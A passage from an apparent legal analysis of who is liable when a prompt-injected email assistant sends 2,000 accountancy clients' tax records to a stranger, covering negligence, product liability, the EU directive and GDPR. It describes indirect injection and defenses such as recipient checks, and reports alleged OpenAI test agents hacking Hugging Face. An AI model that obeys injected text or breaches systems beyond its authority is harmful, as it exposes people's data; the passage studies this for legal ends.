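Schletter, a maker of solar panel mountings, fell for the same fraud in 2016. In *Curry et al v. Schletter Inc*, Judge Martin Reidinger (2018) let the employees' negligence claim proceed, but left open whether North Carolina law imposes such a duty on employers, because the company had not raised the point in its motion to dismiss. He also accepted a distinction between a data breach, in which a hacker takes information, and a "data disclosure", in which the company sends it in reply to a request. The distinction mattered for a separate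 claim under a state statute on intentional disclosure, because Schletter's employee had meant to send the file, even though a fraudster had lied about who wanted it.

The accountancy firm's leak looks like a disclosure because the message came from the firm's own account. But nobody at the firm meant to send it, so a statute that requires intent would be a poor basis for the clients' claim. They could instead claim negligence, which does not require intent.

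Dittman v. UPMC (2018) involved hackers, not a misdirected email. Employees of UPMC, a Pennsylvania hospital group, alleged that a breach had exposed the data of about 62,000 people and that criminals had used it to file false tax returns, according to Midpage's *Dittman, B., Aplt. v. UPMC*. Two lower courts ruled for UPMC, but the Pennsylvania Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in an opinion by Justice Baer (2018). The court reasoned that UPMC had exposed employees to risk by collecting and storing their data, so it had to take reasonable care to protect them from that risk, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *Pennsylvania High Court's Dittman Ruling Makes It Harder To Dismiss Data Breach*. Intermediate appeal courts in other states had already ruled the other way, the Washington Legal Foundation (2019) noted.

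Georgia's highest court reached a different result in McConnell v. Georgia Department of Labor (2019). The department had made a spreadsheet with the names and Social Security numbers of 4,757 people who had applied for unemployment benefits or other services. An employee mistakenly emailed it to about 1,000 recipients, according to Midpage. Thomas McConnell, who was on the list, sued for negligence. The court upheld the dismissal of his claim and rejected the argument that Georgia law imposes a general duty "to all the world" not to create unreasonable risks.

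The law firm FBT Gibbons points out in *Georgia Disallows State-Law Claims for Negligent Disclosure of Personal Data* that McConnell had not alleged that a criminal obtained the data or that anyone suffered identity theft. The ruling may therefore not protect a Georgia business whose records go to a thief. In 2023, a federal appeals court applying Georgia law let a former employee of the retailer Paradies Shops pursue a negligence claim after a ransomware attack.

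All four precedents are pretrial rulings on whether a claim could go forward. At that stage, judges assume the claimants' factual allegations are true, so none of these rulings found that a defendant had been careless.

The firm's clients are less dependent on it than employees are on an employer, since they could have chosen another accountant. But any accountant would have needed their tax records, and only the firm could decide which software had access to its mailbox. A court that followed *Sackin* or *Dittman* would probably find that the firm owed its clients a duty. In a state whose courts read *McConnell* broadly, the clients might need to rely on their contract with the firm.

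### Why a duty is harder to prove against the developer and provider

Schofield listed several factors that New York courts consider, including the relationship between the parties and who was in the best position to avoid the harm. These two factors conflict for the developer. It could have stopped the leak with a few lines of code that checked the recipient, but it had no dealings with the clients and may not have known who they were.

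*McConnell* is therefore a more serious obstacle to a claim against the developer than to one against the firm. The clients could argue by analogy with *Dittman* that supplying software that reads strangers' mail and sends messages is also an act that creates a risk. But UPMC, unlike the developer, had collected the data itself. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the Restatement (Third) of Torts for the general American duty of care, but the Restatement applies that duty to conduct that creates a risk of physical harm, and a leaked tax return is not physical harm.

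The provider is one step further from the leak, because a developer decides whether to connect the provider's general-purpose model to a mailbox. The provider probably knows more about prompt injection than anyone else in the case, and it publishes its own test results. That knowledge makes the harm foreseeable, but foreseeability alone does not usually create a duty. The provider would more likely be liable if it had wrongly assured developers that its API blocked injections, because a careless assurance can create a duty to those who reasonably rely on it. Even then, it would most naturally owe that duty to the developer.

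### What reasonable care would have cost

A defendant breaches its duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A precaution is required if it costs less than the expected loss it avoids, which is the reduction in the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

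The costs and probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose that without safeguards the accountancy firm has a 0.5% chance each year of the $400,000 leak. The expected loss is 0.005 × $400,000, or $2,000 a year. If someone at the firm must approve every message to an outside address, the chance falls to 0.1% and the expected loss to $400. Approval therefore reduces the expected loss by $1,600 a year and costs $250 a year in staff time, so by Hand's test the firm was careless not to require it. The full $400,000 counts even if the clients bear most of it, because the test includes harm to other people.

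The developer could instead have limited the assistant to recipients on the firm's client list. Suppose this costs $500 a year per customer and reduces the risk as much as the approval step does. If the firm has no approval step, the limit is also worth its cost. But once one precaution is in place, adding the other prevents fewer leaks. The table assumes that each one stops four-fifths of the leaks that would otherwise occur.

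| Precaution | Already in place | Yearly cost | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Saving | Due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's approval | Nothing | $250 | $2,000 | $400 | $1,600 | Yes |
| Developer's limit | Nothing | $500 | $2,000 | $400 | $1,600 | Yes |
| Firm's approval | Developer's limit | $250 | $400 | $80 | $320 | Yes |
| Developer's limit | Firm's approval | $500 | $400 | $80 | $320 | No |

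In the running case neither precaution was in place, so both businesses fail the test. Expecting customers to approve their own messages does not by itself excuse the developer, because it sells the same product to many firms and some of them won't. If a share q of its customers require approval, the limit saves an average of $1,600 × (1 − q) + $320 × q per customer, which is more than $500 unless q exceeds about 86%.

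These answers depend on the size of the loss. With no approval step, the developer's limit is worth $500 only if a leak would cost more than $125,000, or more than 625 clients at $200 each. For an accountant with 100 clients, the limit would save $80 a year. A court might reasonably expect the developer to offer the limit as a setting and recommend it to larger firms, but not to require it for everyone.

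The cost of approval depends on how often the assistant writes to people outside the firm. If each approval takes 30 seconds and staff time costs $50 an hour, $250 pays for 600 approvals. Approving 5,000 messages a year would cost about $2,083, more than the $1,600 saved. Requiring approval only for new addresses could be much cheaper and still stop this leak.

The least certain figure is the yearly chance of a leak. Five independent attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would produce the assumed 0.5%. Ten attempts at 1% each would raise the chance to about 9.6% and the expected loss to more than $38,000. Published tests don't show how many attempts a small accountancy firm will face.

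Courts rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, and a jury would more likely hear about what similar businesses do. That evidence could help the developer, since common toolkits for building agents don't check recipients by default, but it would not be conclusive. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), Hand held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that could have received weather warnings. Most tugboat owners did not yet supply radios, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

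It is harder to say what the provider should have done differently, because providers already train their models to resist injections. The clients would need to identify a specific step the provider failed to take, such as making injection detection available through the API. Such a step could easily be worthwhile at scale. If it reduced a firm's yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would save $400 a year per customer with as much at stake as this one.

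### Whether the missing precaution would have stopped the leak

The clients must also prove that the leak would probably not have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care. This is easiest to prove against the developer. The stranger's address was not on the client list, so code that restricted recipients to that list would have blocked the message.

Approval by a person is less certain to work. On the invented figures it prevents 80% of leaks, so it would probably have prevented this one. But in the Anthropic experiment described earlier, human testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the firm's staff did no better, approval would save about $272 a year. That is still more than the $250 it costs, so the firm would be careless to omit it. The clients would nevertheless lose on causation, because approval would probably not have stopped the leak.

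On these figures, the firm is careless not to require approval if approval would stop more than 12.5% of leaks, but the clients can normally prove that this failure caused their loss only if approval would stop more than 50%. Between those values, the firm can be careless without being liable. Evidence about this particular message could change the result, since 2,000 outgoing tax records are easier to notice than a routine command.

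Causation is hardest to prove against the provider because a model can respond differently to the same text each time. Experts could replay the stranger's email many times, with and without the missing safeguard. In Anthropic's test with its stronger coding attacker, safeguards seem to have stopped roughly three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If that rate applied to this email, the clients could argue that detection would probably have stopped it. But the rate is an average, and results differed widely between attacks, so the safeguards might have missed this one.

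### When the stranger's crime breaks the chain

All three businesses would argue that the stranger caused the loss. A later crime can break the chain of causation, which relieves a careless party of liability even if the harm would not have happened without the carelessness. But it usually does not break the chain if the risk of that kind of crime is what made the party's conduct careless. The Restatement (Second) of Torts states this rule for the United States, and English courts have reached similar results.

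In Stansbie v Troman (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief came in and stole jewellery. The English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable, because theft was exactly what locking the door should have prevented. By the same reasoning, the stranger's crime should not excuse the absence of a recipient check, because the check's purpose is to stop an assistant from sending data to people like the stranger.

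The Pennsylvania Supreme Court took a similar view of hacking in *Dittman*, holding that third parties' crimes do not remove a business's duty to protect data on its computers, as the law firm Duane Morris explains in *Pa. Supreme Court Rules Employers Have Legal Duty*. Liability might still not extend to a more remote crime. If somebody bought the leaked records and used an address in them to burgle a client's home, a court could well decide that the burglary was not among the risks that made the leak careless.

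The crime must be foreseeable in general terms, but the stranger's exact wording need not be. A claimant can prove this with earlier warnings, as *Curry* illustrates. According to the employees' complaint, the FBI described a surge in emails impersonating executives in August 2015. In February 2016, the journalist Brian Krebs published an example that asked for W-2 forms, and on 1 March the US tax authority alerted payroll and human resources staff to the same fraud. Schletter learned of its leak on 13 April.

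Indirect injection has a comparable public record, from the disclosure of EchoLeak in June 2025 to the criminal campaigns of October 2026, so a developer of email assistants would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. A small accountancy firm could argue this more easily, because a court would compare it with a reasonable accountant, who may not read security research. The W-2 alert went directly to the kind of staff who handled the forms, so it would matter whether the developer or a professional body had warned accountants as clearly about injection.

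Mukherjee and Chang argue that an AI system's autonomy can make it hard to tell whether harm was foreseeable and how a person's instruction led to the result. They propose that courts use a system's observable features as evidence of human fault, treating its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. Autonomy is less of an obstacle in an injection case than in many of the situations they consider. It was enough to foresee that the assistant might follow a stranger's text and that it had permission to send mail, without foreseeing which steps it would choose. Their approach would also direct attention to the missing recipient check, which the clients would want a court to examine.

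### Losses that American courts may refuse to hear or compensate

A claimant in a US federal court needs standing, which requires a concrete injury. The Supreme Court tightened this requirement in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other security threats. It had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Court held that these people could sue for damages over the reports. The other 6,332 could not, because an error that stayed in TransUnion's files had not injured them. A risk of future harm alone could not support a claim for damages.

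*Sackin* predates *TransUnion*. Schofield found standing because the stolen data created an imminent risk of identity theft and the employees had paid for services to prevent it. The risk of identity theft is a weaker basis for standing after *TransUnion*. But in 2023 the federal appeals court that covers New York allowed a former employee of the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan to sue after hackers obtained her Social Security number. The court compared the exposure of her data to the long-recognised wrong of publicising private facts, and also counted as harm the money and time she spent protecting herself. In another case, over General Electric employees' data, a court rejected a challenge to standing and followed *Sackin* on duty, according to an extract published by the law firm Severson.

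The accountancy firm's clients resemble the 1,853 class members in TransUnion v. Ramirez more than the other 6,332, because their records reached an outsider. Clients who have already lost money clearly have an injury. The position of those who are only worried is less certain, and federal appeals courts differ on how much evidence of misuse to require. A $400,000 dispute between a firm and its mostly local clients would probably go to a state court, where the federal standing rule does not apply.

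The clients would still have to prove damage to succeed in negligence. In *Sackin*, Schofield accepted the cost of preventive services as damage. New York law requires victims to take reasonable steps to limit their losses, so refusing to compensate them for those steps would have put them in what she called a "Catch-22". If part of each client's $200 went on identity monitoring, the ruling supports recovering that part.

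A further obstacle is the economic loss rule, which often bars negligence claims for purely financial losses when nobody has suffered physical injury or property damage. Its purposes include keeping disputes between contracting parties within the terms they agreed and preventing one careless act from creating liability to an unlimited number of people. In 2001, New York's highest court relied on the second purpose when it refused to let local businesses recover income they had lost after a construction collapse closed streets in midtown Manhattan.

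The rule did not bar the claims in *Sackin* or *Dittman*, because both courts found a duty to protect data that did not depend on a contract. Reidinger also declined to dismiss the claim in *Curry* under the rule, because it was too early to say whether the alleged duty came from the employment contract or elsewhere. Courts in a stricter state could limit the accountancy firm's clients to suing for breach of contract.

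They don't have that alternative against the developer or provider. The fear of unlimited liability is less persuasive here than in the Manhattan case, because the stranger received the records of 2,000 identifiable people. But the losses are still purely financial, and the clients had no relationship with either company. This is probably the hardest obstacle to suing either company in negligence.

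English law has no equivalent of federal standing, but it also limits claims for purely financial loss. A claimant can usually recover only if the defendant took on responsibility toward them, as an accountant normally does for a client but a distant software supplier does not. In Warren v DSG Retail (2021), the High Court struck out a customer's negligence claim against an electronics retailer that hackers had attacked. It did so because data protection legislation already governed the retailer's duties, and because distress that falls short of a psychiatric illness is not damage in negligence. The second reason would not apply to the clients, who lost money, but the first still would, so in England they may do better with a claim under data protection law or their contract.

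### The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the allegation that OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests without the classifiers it normally uses to block dangerous hacking. About 700 agents allegedly took part in the attack, using leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to obtain confidential information from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI called the attack a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

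Nobody had tricked these agents with injected text, so the case does not concern how a stranger's crime affects a careless company's liability. LASST alleges unfair competition rather than negligence, based partly on a breach of California's computer-crime statute. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, the complaint accuses OpenAI's employees or officers of causing the access with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness". That accusation is much more serious than carelessness and would be difficult to make against the accountancy firm's developer.

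LASST is seeking an injunction, not damages. Because it was not the company that OpenAI's agents hacked, it must show an injury of its own, and it relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. A court could find that injury insufficient and dismiss the case without deciding who is responsible for an agent's conduct. If the case goes further, a ruling on AB 316, which bars the defence in California that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, might be the most useful result for injection disputes. No ruling in the case has been reported.

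Four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies on 12 November, asking the same California court to freeze development of the most advanced models. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed by Platkin LLP and others, cites the Hugging Face attack and lists LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, among the lawyers. This case has even less to do with a leaked mailbox, since it concerns whether companies may build such systems at all. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

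A claim by Hugging Face for its own losses would reveal more about negligence, because a court might have to decide whether OpenAI owed a duty to an outside company and which safeguards were reasonable. Whitmer called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said LASST had sued because Hugging Face was not taking action.

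## Is an agent that can be injected a defective product?

A court in the United States or the European Union could well find the accountancy firm's assistant defective, but the finding would probably bring the 2,000 clients little money. Product liability law mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, not for leaked tax returns.

The clients would still want to consider a product liability claim, because it avoids two difficulties with suing the developer in negligence. A manufacturer can be liable to anyone whom a defect foreseeably injures, including bystanders who never dealt with the manufacturer. Liability is also usually strict, so the injured person must prove a defect but not carelessness.

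### Product or service

In American law, strict liability applies to products, while a business that provides a service is normally liable only for negligence. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, also count as products if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible personal property.

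The drafters left later courts to classify software, and *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (Kaplinsky and Geistfeld, 2026) discusses the resulting confusion. Mark Geistfeld, who leads the Institute's project on civil liability for AI, explains that tangibility mattered because a manufacturer's safety decisions are fixed in the finished object, which a court can judge without examining the manufacturer's conduct. Much software is similar in this respect. For example, the accountancy firm's developer gives every customer an assistant that reads and sends mail in one loop and doesn't check recipients.

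The best-known ruling on an AI system is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character A.I., an app for talking with artificial characters, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of them and killed himself. The company argued that its app was a service. The court noted that judges generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, as when one rejected a claim that a video game had inspired a stabbing. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app had distracted the driver. The *Garcia* court made the same distinction, treating Character A.I. as a product so far as the claims arose from its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than from ideas expressed in the app.

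This ruling only let the claims proceed. The court refused to certify an early appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. No higher court reviewed the decision.

Other courts are divided, and *Are Apps Products?* (Sanchez, 2026) finds that trial courts reach inconsistent answers because they lack guiding authority. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. Geistfeld recalls newspapers treating such verdicts as product liability, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the product claims never reached the jury because the court had held that social media platforms are services. The article argues for extending product liability and prefers the approach of another California court, which called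 the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" in a case about drug sales on Snapchat.

Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, see courts moving toward *Garcia*'s approach of judging particular features instead of classifying software as a whole. They warn that a company may have to disclose its design decisions and internal tests long before it wins on the legal issues. For a small developer, that disclosure could matter more than the final ruling.

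A product claim can also fail on other grounds. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in July 2025 a New York appeals court ruled 3–2 that social media companies were immune from product claims over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. The court relied on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. The case has since gone to New York's highest court, according to the Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The assistant's developer might try the same defence, since a stranger wrote the email. But the clients' complaint would be that the developer's software sent their records away, not that the developer published the email.

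OpenAI has argued that a chatbot can't be a product, in asking a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In California, Murphy (2026) ordered a group of suits against the company to be coordinated as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, but that title doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product. A bill in the U.S. Senate would declare that AI systems are products.

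An email agent is easier to treat as a product than a chatbot is. Geistfeld objects that separating content from design works poorly for AI because every output of a model is information. The assistant's harmful output was also text, but the developer's software carried it out as a command, without anyone reading it and acting on its ideas. Mukherjee and Chang argue that product law assumes tools with little autonomy. That objection is fair when a system does something its maker could not have planned for, but it is weaker here because the developer settled the features at issue, including permission to send and the lack of a recipient check, before selling the assistant.

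### A safer design that does less

The assistant leaked the records while working as designed, so the clients would need to show that the design itself was defective. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Many states require claimants to prove such an alternative. The alternative need not have been on sale, but it must have been feasible when the developer supplied the product.

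CaMeL, a research system that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans actions, is an obvious candidate for a reasonable alternative design. It completes somewhat fewer tasks than an undefended system and costs more to run, but it could still be reasonable because courts weigh those disadvantages against the harm it would prevent. CaMeL summarises the day's mail easily, so the main disadvantage for that task is the extra computing cost.

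This reasoning has a limit. The Texas Supreme Court remarked in Caterpillar v. Shears (1995) that two more wheels and a cab would make a motorcycle safer, but it would no longer be a motorcycle. A developer could make a similar argument about an assistant sold to handle whatever arrives in the mailbox, a job CaMeL is poorly suited to. If customers buy the assistant for this ability, an assistant without it is arguably a different product.

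The clients need only one reasonable alternative that would have prevented this leak, though, so they don't have to defend CaMeL. A check on recipients would have prevented it without affecting summaries. On the invented figures in the negligence example, limiting the assistant to the firm's client list saved more than it cost. The developer could reply that customers need to write to new addresses, but it could allow this by asking them to confirm each new address.

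This comparison is close to Hand's test for negligence, so strict liability helps the clients less with design defects than its name suggests. It still helps somewhat, because courts generally treat a manufacturer as having an expert's knowledge of its product. A small software company could not excuse itself by showing that nobody there followed security research.

### What people expect, and what a warning can do

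California also lets claimants prove a design defect by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The court in the Meta and YouTube case thought this test was unworkable for social media because people use social media in different ways. Expectations of a mail assistant probably vary less. People who ask for a summary of their mail expect the assistant not to send their clients' tax records to a stranger, and they don't need to understand language models to expect this.

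The developer's best answer comes from Soule v. General Motors (1994), in which the California Supreme Court reserved the test for failures that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Few jurors know how reliably a model can distinguish an email's text from the user's request. If the judge agreed that the question was too technical for jurors to judge that way, the clients could use California's alternative risk-benefit test. It resembles the Restatement's, except that once claimants show that the design caused their injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

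A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. The developer could have told the firm that the assistant might follow instructions hidden in emails. To win, the clients would have to show that a warning would have changed what happened, perhaps because the firm would have refused to connect a mailbox full of tax records. According to *Garcia*, a failure-to-warn claim does not succeed if the claimant already knew the risk or did not read the warnings supplied. The *Garcia* court let the claim proceed because the mother alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. Here the warning would have gone to the firm, although its clients bore much of the loss.

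Even if the developer warned the firm, under the Restatement a warning does not excuse a manufacturer that could reasonably have designed out the danger. In Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez (1998), a mechanic mounted a tyre on a wheel of the wrong size, despite a prominent label warning that this could cause an explosion, and the tyre exploded. The Texas Supreme Court upheld a finding of defect because a safer tyre design was available. A warning about injection would be even less useful than that label. The mechanic could have chosen another wheel, but the firm's staff could not see the hidden text, and they could avoid strangers' emails only by giving up the task they had bought the assistant to do.

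### Is an injectable model a sound component?

Whether the model provider is liable depends largely on the Restatement's rule for component suppliers. A supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. If the component was sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

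The usual reason for protecting suppliers is that they can't inspect every product that contains their parts. In 1996, a federal appeals court declined to hold DuPont liable for jaw implants that contained its Teflon. Teflon was safe in many other uses, and another company had designed the implants. A model provider could similarly argue that its model might safely answer questions in one product and summarise documents in another, and that the danger to the clients arose when the developer connected it to a mailbox with permission to send. The clients also can't point to an immune model that the provider should have supplied instead. If every language model is "inherently confusable", as David C maintains, that weakness alone can't distinguish a defective model from a sound one.

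The comparison with Teflon is weak in one respect, because DuPont did not make Teflon for jaw implants, whereas providers train models to call tools and sell them for use in agents. Such a model is supposed to follow the user's instructions and ignore a stranger's, so one that fails to do this is more like a brake that sometimes doesn't respond than a raw material used in the wrong product. Geistfeld adds that AI systems differ from an ordinary chain of parts and assembly because everything is built on the base model, and only its developer controls the original training. Companies that build on the model may fine-tune it or monitor its use, but they can't repeat that training. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can also improve it after sale, which a supplier of Teflon cannot do.

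Comparing a model with others available for the same work seems the fairest way to judge whether it is defective. In PromptArmor's tests, injections rarely succeeded against the most resistant model but usually succeeded against the least resistant. The most resistant model would be hard to call defective just because it sometimes fails, since no competitor does better. The least resistant would be much harder to defend, because competing models are evidence that a safer design was feasible. The clients would still have to prove that a more resistant model would have ignored this particular email.

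Participating in a product's design is a separate basis for liability. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character A.I. and supplied cloud infrastructure that the app could not exist without. The court held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as a component manufacturer. Publishing a technique that Character Technologies later copied would not have been enough. The court also distinguished an earlier case in which a company had not substantially participated in integrating car seats merely by designing them with the carmaker Saturn.

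A provider that offers every developer the same API and instructions therefore has a good defence. The defence weakens if the provider's engineers helped plan the mail assistant, or if the provider supplied a ready-made agent that could already both read and send mail. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI built both the agent and the model, so it could not have relied on the protection for component suppliers for that product.

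### The loss that strict liability leaves out

Even if the clients prove all of this, American strict product liability normally compensates financial loss only when it follows from harm to people or property. The clients' $400,000 loss doesn't, because their records remain intact in the firm's mailbox and nobody has been physically hurt. A product liability claim therefore avoids the duty problem in negligence but is still subject to the economic loss rule. Chatbot cases such as *Garcia* don't face this obstacle because they concern deaths.

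An injection that made the assistant delete files, rather than leak them, would raise the question of whether data counts as property, on which American courts disagree. English law is narrower because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to goods and electricity, which probably excludes an assistant supplied online, and doesn't cover purely financial loss.

### What the European directive changes

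The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, settles much that American courts are still disputing. It treats software as a product. This includes AI systems and software supplied as an online service, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially (IAPP, 2024). The accountancy firm's developer would count as a manufacturer. A component can be intangible, so the model behind the API could count as one, with the provider as its manufacturer.

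The new rules cover only products that go on sale or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. An assistant already on sale before that date generally stays under the older rules, but a substantial software update may make it count as a new product. Member states have until the same date to put the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Anyone relying on the directive has to check the law of the state concerned, and the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, lists the measures that governments have reported. If a state is late, a client there can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

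Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. They must also consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which for a mail assistant includes reading messages from strangers. Claimants do not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, though evidence of one would help. A better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective. According to the directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

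The directive also helps claimants with evidence. A client who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the developer to disclose relevant material, such as the assistant's log. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, and sending out tax records in response to a request for a summary looks like one. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can also obtain a presumption of defect or causation by showing that it is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. By contrast, Geistfeld expects causation to be among the most contentious issues in American AI cases, because models behave probabilistically.

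The stranger's crime would not reduce the developer's liability to the clients. The directive does not allow liability to be reduced on the ground that a third party also contributed to the damage, and its recitals specifically mention someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. A court therefore need not decide, as an American negligence court might, whether the crime broke the chain of causation.

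The provider is liable if a defect in its model made the assistant defective. It has a defence, which resembles the American component rule, if it proves that the defect was attributable to the assistant's design or to the developer's instructions. The provider would point to the missing recipient check, and the developer would answer that the model was less resistant to injection than buyers were entitled to expect.

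If both are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so an injured person can collect the whole amount from either. The one that pays can seek recourse from the other under national law. A manufacturer can agree to waive recourse against a small or very small business that supplied a software component, but this won't help the accountancy firm's developer, because the model provider supplied the component. Neither company can exclude or limit its liability to an injured person by contract, though they can agree how to split the cost between themselves.

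### Disclosure is not destruction

The clients can claim only if they suffered damage the directive covers. The European Parliament lists death and personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property, and the "destruction or corruption of data" not used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, which excludes the firm and any client that is a company.

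Disclosure alone is almost certainly outside the directive. The 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, covered "loss or corruption of data". "Loss" could arguably have included a leak, since security specialists call software that blocks leaks "data loss prevention". The adopted text replaced "loss" with "destruction", which plainly doesn't describe copying. This change makes it difficult for a client to argue that data is corrupted, in a loose sense, when it falls into a criminal's hands. The recitals remove most of the remaining doubt by distinguishing destruction and corruption from data leaks, and by stating that purely financial loss and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give rise to liability.

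The limit on professional data is also stricter than in the proposal, which excluded only data used exclusively for professional purposes. Even if the stranger's text had made the assistant delete the tax records, the loss would probably not qualify, because the firm used them for its work. If an assistant deleted a private user's family photographs, the loss would be covered, including the cost of recovering them. If the user could restore them from a free backup, there might be no financial loss to claim.

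Psychological harm is a narrower basis for a claim. A client who developed a diagnosed anxiety disorder after the leak could claim for treatment and lost earnings. Distress or worry about identity theft would not be enough without a medically recognised condition. The client would also have to show that the leak caused the illness, which could be difficult for someone with earlier problems or other causes of stress. A court could reasonably reject any objection from the developer that leaking documents is not a failure of "safety", because the directive expressly covers both cybersecurity and psychological health.

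Suppose 20 of the 2,000 clients could prove such an illness. They could recover losses the illness caused, but probably not the $200 each lost from the leak itself. The other 1,980 would have no product claim. The results differ for other kinds of harm.

| Harm caused by an injected assistant | US strict product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A client pays for identity monitoring | Normally not covered | Not covered |
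| A client develops a diagnosed psychiatric illness | Doubtful without physical injury | Covered, if the client proves the link |
| The assistant deletes the firm's client records | Disputed, because data may not be property | Probably not covered, because the firm used them professionally |
| The assistant deletes a private user's photographs | Disputed for the same reason | Covered |

A second European proposal, the 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have been more useful to people whose data had leaked. It covered claims based on fault and would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. It also let national law decide which kinds of damage could be compensated, instead of setting a closed list. Its rules on disclosing evidence applied only to high-risk systems, which an ordinary mail assistant probably isn't. The European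 Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Most of the accountancy firm's clients would therefore have to rely on national negligence law, their contracts or data protection law.

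## What do data protection and security laws require of each party?

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, data protection law probably gives the 2,000 clients their best claim. It covers distress as well as purely financial loss, it doesn't require a contract, and it makes the accountancy firm prove that its security was adequate. The United States has no general law of this kind. California lets people sue over some data breaches, but only if the business is fairly large, so a small accountancy firm may be exempt.

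### Controllers, processors and the accountancy firm

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers nearly every use of information about identifiable people. It applies to organisations based in the EU and to those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, which remains similar on the points discussed here.

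Under the definitions on EUR-Lex, a controller "determines the purposes and means" of using personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. The accountancy firm is a controller because it decided to keep its clients' tax records in a mailbox and connect an assistant to them. The developer is a processor because its software searches and sends mail for the firm. The model provider is also a processor, working for the developer, because the text of the firm's emails passes through its servers.

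The roles depend on what each company does with the data, so they can change with the product. If the developer also trains a new product on the firm's emails, it is a controller for that training because the purpose is its own. That would not make it the controller for the leak, which happened while the assistant was working for the firm. But if the stranger had stolen the developer's training copy, the clients could sue the developer as a controller.

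A model provider that only answers API requests remains a processor. If it keeps the prompts for its own research, it is a controller for that research. If the developer downloads a model and runs the model on its own servers, the provider never handles the emails and has neither role. The clients would then have no GDPR claim against the provider, even if its model resists injections poorly.

The GDPR exempts individuals engaged in "a purely personal or household activity". If an assistant leaks a friend's medical news from someone's private mailbox, the friend can't use the GDPR against the mailbox's owner. The exemption does not protect the company that supplied the assistant, and in a consumer product that company often decides enough about the data to be a controller. A freelance bookkeeper who keeps clients' records in a personal account could not rely on the exemption for those records.

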